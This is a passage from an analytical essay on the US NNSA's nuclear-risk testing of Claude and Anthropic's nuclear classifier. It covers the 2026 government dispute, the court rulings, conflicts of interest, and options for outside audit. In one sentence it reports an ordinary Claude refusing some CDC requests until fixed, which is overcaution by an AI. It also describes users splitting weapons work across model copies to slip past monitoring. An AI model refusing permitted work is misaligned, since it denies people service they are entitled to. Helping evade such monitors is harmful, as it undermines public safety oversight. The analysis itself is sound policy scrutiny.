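Filtering also requires someone to decide which documents are dangerous. NNSA's indicator list could be used for this as well as for sorting conversations, and an American open-weight developer could in principle apply for it. The developer would have to keep both the list and the removed documents private, since the collected documents would be useful to someone building a weapon. Mistakes would also take longer to correct, because Anthropic can revise its classifier while Claude stays in service,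 but a developer that finds a gap in its filter may have to train the whole model again. Filtering also provides no early warning, because nobody else knows when someone running the model on their own computer asks it for help with a bomb.

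## Dependence on the government, secrecy and outside scrutiny

NNSA's testing of Claude is voluntary for both the agency and Anthropic. In a 2024 memorandum, President Biden directed the Department of Energy to prepare for such tests but gave it no power to require companies to provide their models. In early 2026, a quarrel between Anthropic and a different department disrupted NNSA's work with the company within days.

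### What each side could withdraw

NNSA gets an early look at a leading model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, and may get a warning if a Claude user seems to be trying to build such a weapon. Anthropic gets the agency's judgments and can tell customers and regulators that government specialists have examined its model. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* argues for cooperation as a way to combine the different strengths of industry and government. NNSA's Wendin Smith has argued that AI has profoundly changed national security, according to Digi24's *Guvernul SUA se teme că AI-ul ar putea crea o armă nucleară*.

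If NNSA and Anthropic stopped working together, NNSA could still subscribe to the public version of Claude and question it like any other customer, although its staff could not type secrets into it. Anthropic would have no substitute for NNSA. It could hire retired weapons scientists, but they are not allowed to confirm that an answer contains a secret.

It is unclear whether NNSA could take back its list of risk indicators. An agreement on controlled information may require the recipient to return or destroy the documents when the work ends. But the classifier presumably contains much of the list, and Anthropic's engineers will remember some of it. If the terms also covered anything derived from the list, Anthropic might have to switch off the classifier when the agreement ended.

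Anthropic could also switch it off by choice, and users would not notice.

### How the dispute reached NNSA

The quarrel was with the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Nuclear weapons came up in the dispute, though the classifier was not at issue. Salem, citing the Washington Post, reported that the argument reached a crisis over whether, in a hypothetical nuclear attack, the military could use Claude to shoot down a missile launched at the United States.

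On February 27, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced the same day that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets his department exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use a Claude model.

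In early March, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that it was funding wherever they used Anthropic's AI, and it sent the company stop-work orders. These instructions became public through Anthropic's lawsuit. NNSA's statement to Salem, published on March 6, had mentioned only a review of contracts and uses.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not specify which projects the instructions covered. NNSA's staff can't test Claude without running it, so an order to pause funded work that used the model would normally include the tests. The stop-work orders are more ambiguous. Agencies issue them under contracts, which suggests that NNSA had at least one with Anthropic, but it might have been for the testing, for software the laboratories were buying, or both.

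Trump's order did not distinguish between using Claude as a tool and examining it for dangers. This is strange, because officials who distrust a company have more reason to test what it sells to the public. An exception for safety testing would not have weakened the government's position in its dispute over military uses, and a future order of this kind could easily include one.

### What the courts restored

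Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in California, issued a preliminary injunction that stopped agencies from carrying out the president's order while the case went on. The injunction applied to the Department of Energy, and therefore to NNSA, and required the government to report by April 6 on the steps it had taken to comply.

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing the government's views. The orders she held unlawful included the Department of Energy's. The agencies had argued that they were doing "internal IT housekeeping", an ordinary choice among AI products, but Lin noted that one after another had cut ties with Anthropic immediately after the president told them to. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security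 than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic.

A month later, on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law. The court held, two to one, that a supplier can be a supply chain risk without hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the ruling lets the Department of War keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while Lin's injunction still protects the company from the other measures. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

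NNSA belongs to the Department of Energy, so the September ruling does not require it to drop Anthropic. The ruling may still affect the weapons laboratories, which also do work for the military. When Hegseth announced the first designation, some federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude. R&D World's *Can your lab still use Claude?* reported that research organizations were freezing new uses of Claude and separating accounts by contract. A cautious laboratory lawyer might treat a safety test like any other use.

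Lin's ruling bars NNSA from dropping Anthropic because the president told it to punish the company. NNSA can still end the partnership because it is short of money, its specialists are busy or it prefers another company's model. The injunction expressly left agencies free to take any lawful action that had been open to them before February 27, and it did not require NNSA to start a test.

None of these rulings establishes whether the testing resumed. The government argued in the summer that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and Lin replied that this was because of her injunction. NNSA's agreement with the company may well have stayed formally in force. The April compliance report should show whether NNSA withdrew its stop-work orders, but a withdrawal would not prove that anyone resumed testing Claude. Judging by the public record, the tests probably paused in March 2026 and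 could lawfully have restarted from the end of that month.

The difference matters because Anthropic kept releasing models. It announced Mythos on April 7 and has released several more since, most recently Fable 5.2 in November. If NNSA never resumed its work, its specialists may not have examined any of them.

### The restrictions of June

In June the administration used a different power, ordering Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* that the company had suspended both. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic disabled them for every customer to comply, while maintaining that the security concern behind the directive did not justify it. A White House official told Axios that the administration had never wanted this but "our hands were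 tied" (*They screwed us*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions after a dispute of some weeks, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

The directive did not concern nuclear weapons, but it came while Lin's injunction was in force, which showed that a court victory over one order had not made the relationship stable. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that some government users also lost access to one of the models, including parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence.

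Other cooperation continued throughout. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, and intelligence agencies used it to look for weaknesses in their own computers, which was help they urgently wanted. Testing Claude for nuclear risks mainly protects the public from a rare event, so an agency under political pressure would find it easier to let that work lapse.

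Ten days before the June directive, Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their release. Developers may decline to take part. If NNSA's specialists joined that vetting, they would no longer need a separate agreement with each company to test its models for nuclear risks, though they would still need the company's consent.

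### What Anthropic can run alone

A break with NNSA would not stop the classifier, which runs on Anthropic's own computers. It would stop the work that requires knowledge of real weapons:

| Task | Who does it | If NNSA withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Run the classifier on Claude's traffic | Anthropic | Continues, unless the terms for the list forbid it |
| Adjust the threshold and clear false flags caused by the news | Anthropic | Continues |
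| Write new test prompts | Anthropic | Continues, but no weapons specialist checks the labels |
| Revise the risk indicators | NNSA | Stops |
| Compare a new model's answers with secret information | NNSA | Stops |

The last task is the most urgent because each result applies to only one model. Marina Favaro of Anthropic said in an interview quoted by Gault that NNSA had been testing "successive Claude models" in its own secure cloud and sending the company feedback.

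The indicator list should last longer, because the physics of a first weapon doesn't change. But people use Claude differently over time. Anthropic wrote its test prompts in 2025 to resemble conversations, whereas the missile builders it later caught in Yemen split their work among several copies of Claude. A nuclear project organized that way might never produce a conversation like any of the 300 test prompts.

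Suppose that every three months, 3 percent of the concerning conversations that the classifier would have caught change to a form it doesn't recognize. After a year, its detection rate would fall from 94.8 to about 84 percent (0.948 × 0.97⁴). Anthropic would not see the decline in its own tests, because the classifier would still catch 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts in the old test set. Anthropic could write new prompts in the new form, but it would be guessing which of them should worry a weapons designer.

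### Testing a product and buying it

Anthropic announced the classifier at the end of a successful summer of selling to the government. In June 2025 Claude received the highest level of federal cloud authorization for unclassified work. In July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. That month Anthropic also announced, in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*, that about 10,000 people at one of the two weapons design laboratories would get access to Claude to support research, including work on nuclear deterrence. In August Anthropic agreed to supply a government version, Claude Gov, to all three branches of the federal government.

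When Anthropic later described its hopes for the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's program to speed up research with AI, it listed the classifier among its past projects with the department and wrote that it wanted to expand the relationship. Advertising this work is not improper, but Anthropic has a financial reason to describe the project as a success.

NNSA also has a conflict of interest, because its laboratories use the products that its specialists judge. If Livermore was one of the unnamed laboratories that helped develop the classifier, some of its staff may have been judging how dangerous Claude was while their managers were making it available to everyone on site. They could also have favored a lenient classifier because their own research involves questions that a strict one might block. Specialists at a laboratory that uses a competitor's models might instead judge Claude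 too harshly. Los Alamos, for example, uses models from its partner OpenAI, a rival of Claude's developer.

I know of no case where any of this changed a result.

The usual safeguard is to separate the people who test a product from those who buy it, and to disclose who did each. NNSA could do both without revealing anything secret.

The September appeals ruling adds a less obvious pressure, because the court counted Anthropic's past refusals of government requests against it even though the company had later resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority as looking at "*what* Anthropic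 does, not *why*" in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception.

On the majority's reading, a nuclear filter that wrongly blocked a government scientist could become evidence that its maker is an unreliable supplier. This doesn't threaten a monitor on the public version of Claude, but it gives companies a reason to remove such safeguards from anything they sell to the government. Anthropic had already partly done so with Claude Gov, where the safeguard records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

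### Whether a private company should have this access

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to the partnership partly because she doubts that it works. According to Digi24, she also asks whether the public wants largely unregulated private corporations to have access to extremely sensitive national security information about military systems, nuclear weapons or even nuclear energy.

For the classifier alone, the government is known to have given Anthropic only broad feedback on the tests, an unclassified list and corrections to labels. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see the prompts and can't alter or shut down the model when the Department of War runs Claude on its own systems. The same may be true of NNSA's cloud, although the court was not describing it.

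Khlaaf's worry applies more strongly to the company's other work for the government. Anthropic received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and thousands of people at a weapons laboratory can use Claude for their daily work. Even if every question is unclassified, enough of them together could reveal which problems the laboratory is working on. The risk depends on where the laboratory's conversations are stored and who can read them.

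Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists takes a more favorable view and told reporters that he thought cooperation between AI companies and the government was a good thing. He did not find current models very worrying in most cases, but he thought some caution was sensible because nobody knew what models would be able to do in five years. His view and Khlaaf's are partly compatible, because NNSA can test a model thoroughly while sharing very little with the company, and published accounts suggest that it has tried to do so.

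The events of 2026 also showed that parts of the same government can disagree about whom to trust. NNSA had given Anthropic a controlled list of warning signs about nuclear weapons. Six months after the classifier's announcement, a Department of War memorandum called the company a "hostile party". Lin found that the department had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2.

### Who could check

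Neither NNSA nor Anthropic can verify the whole system, because NNSA does not have users' conversations and Anthropic does not have the detailed test results. An outside auditor would need access to both, which would require a security clearance, Anthropic's consent and strict rules on users' privacy.

Congress is the most obvious source of outside scrutiny, because its committees can question NNSA behind closed doors and hear classified results. But the public has to rely on what members choose to repeat. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said at a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, attributing the claim to the head of the NSA. An official later told the Associated Press that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to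 comment. A member's remark about NNSA's classified results could mislead the public just as badly, by overstating or understating the risk, and nobody who knew the facts would be free to correct it.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has staff with clearances and could examine how NNSA runs its tests. The Department of Energy's inspector general could do the same from inside the department. Both are better placed to inspect NNSA than to inspect Anthropic. They could find out whether NNSA wrote down what would count as a dangerous answer before it began testing, but they would find it harder to learn whether Anthropic's reviewers were reading what the classifier flagged.

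CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, already works with the companies, but it is not independent of the White House. Several Commerce Department offices removed Anthropic's products in early March, after a presidential order that also applied to NNSA. An auditor inside the executive branch could therefore lose access to Claude just when a check on NNSA's withdrawal would be most useful.

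A private auditor with a clearance would be less exposed to this. One of its simplest jobs would be to confirm that the classifier is on. Suppose Anthropic told the auditor in confidence that the classifier examined a randomly chosen tenth of conversations, and the auditor slipped 50 plainly concerning test conversations into Claude's traffic. At the published detection rate, a working classifier would have less than a 1 percent chance of flagging none of them (0.9052⁵⁰). If the company's records showed no flags on the test conversations, the classifier would almost certainly be off or examining much less traffic than Anthropic had said.

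The courts have been the most effective source of information so far, although only by accident. The stop-work orders became public in Anthropic's lawsuit because the government had to file the documents that showed what its agencies had done. Anthropic did not sue to reveal how NNSA tests AI models, and the judge did not need that information.

NNSA and Anthropic could publish some facts about the partnership without an auditor or lawsuit, because those facts contain no information about weapons. They include the date of the agency's last test, the name of the newest model it covered and the date NNSA last revised the indicators. Anyone could then tell whether the partnership was active.

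### Britain as a second tester

Britain has both of the institutions that a similar partnership would need: the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and maintains the country's warheads. The institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 covered nuclear capabilities. If people from the weapons establishment judged Claude's answers, Britain has a rough equivalent of NNSA's testing, but if the judges had only public knowledge, the tests had the same gap as OpenAI's unclassified ones.

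A British check would be valuable because American politics would influence it less. The institute was still testing Anthropic's newest models in November 2026, after the company's worst year of relations with the US government. A 1958 agreement already lets the two governments exchange information about nuclear weapons, so British specialists could in principle work from NNSA's indicators, or label the same test prompts without seeing NNSA's answers. Disagreements between the two sets of labels would show where NNSA's indicators were too broad or too narrow.

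Britain would still depend on American permission in some circumstances. Read literally, the June directive would have excluded the British institute, along with everyone else abroad, because its testers are foreign nationals.
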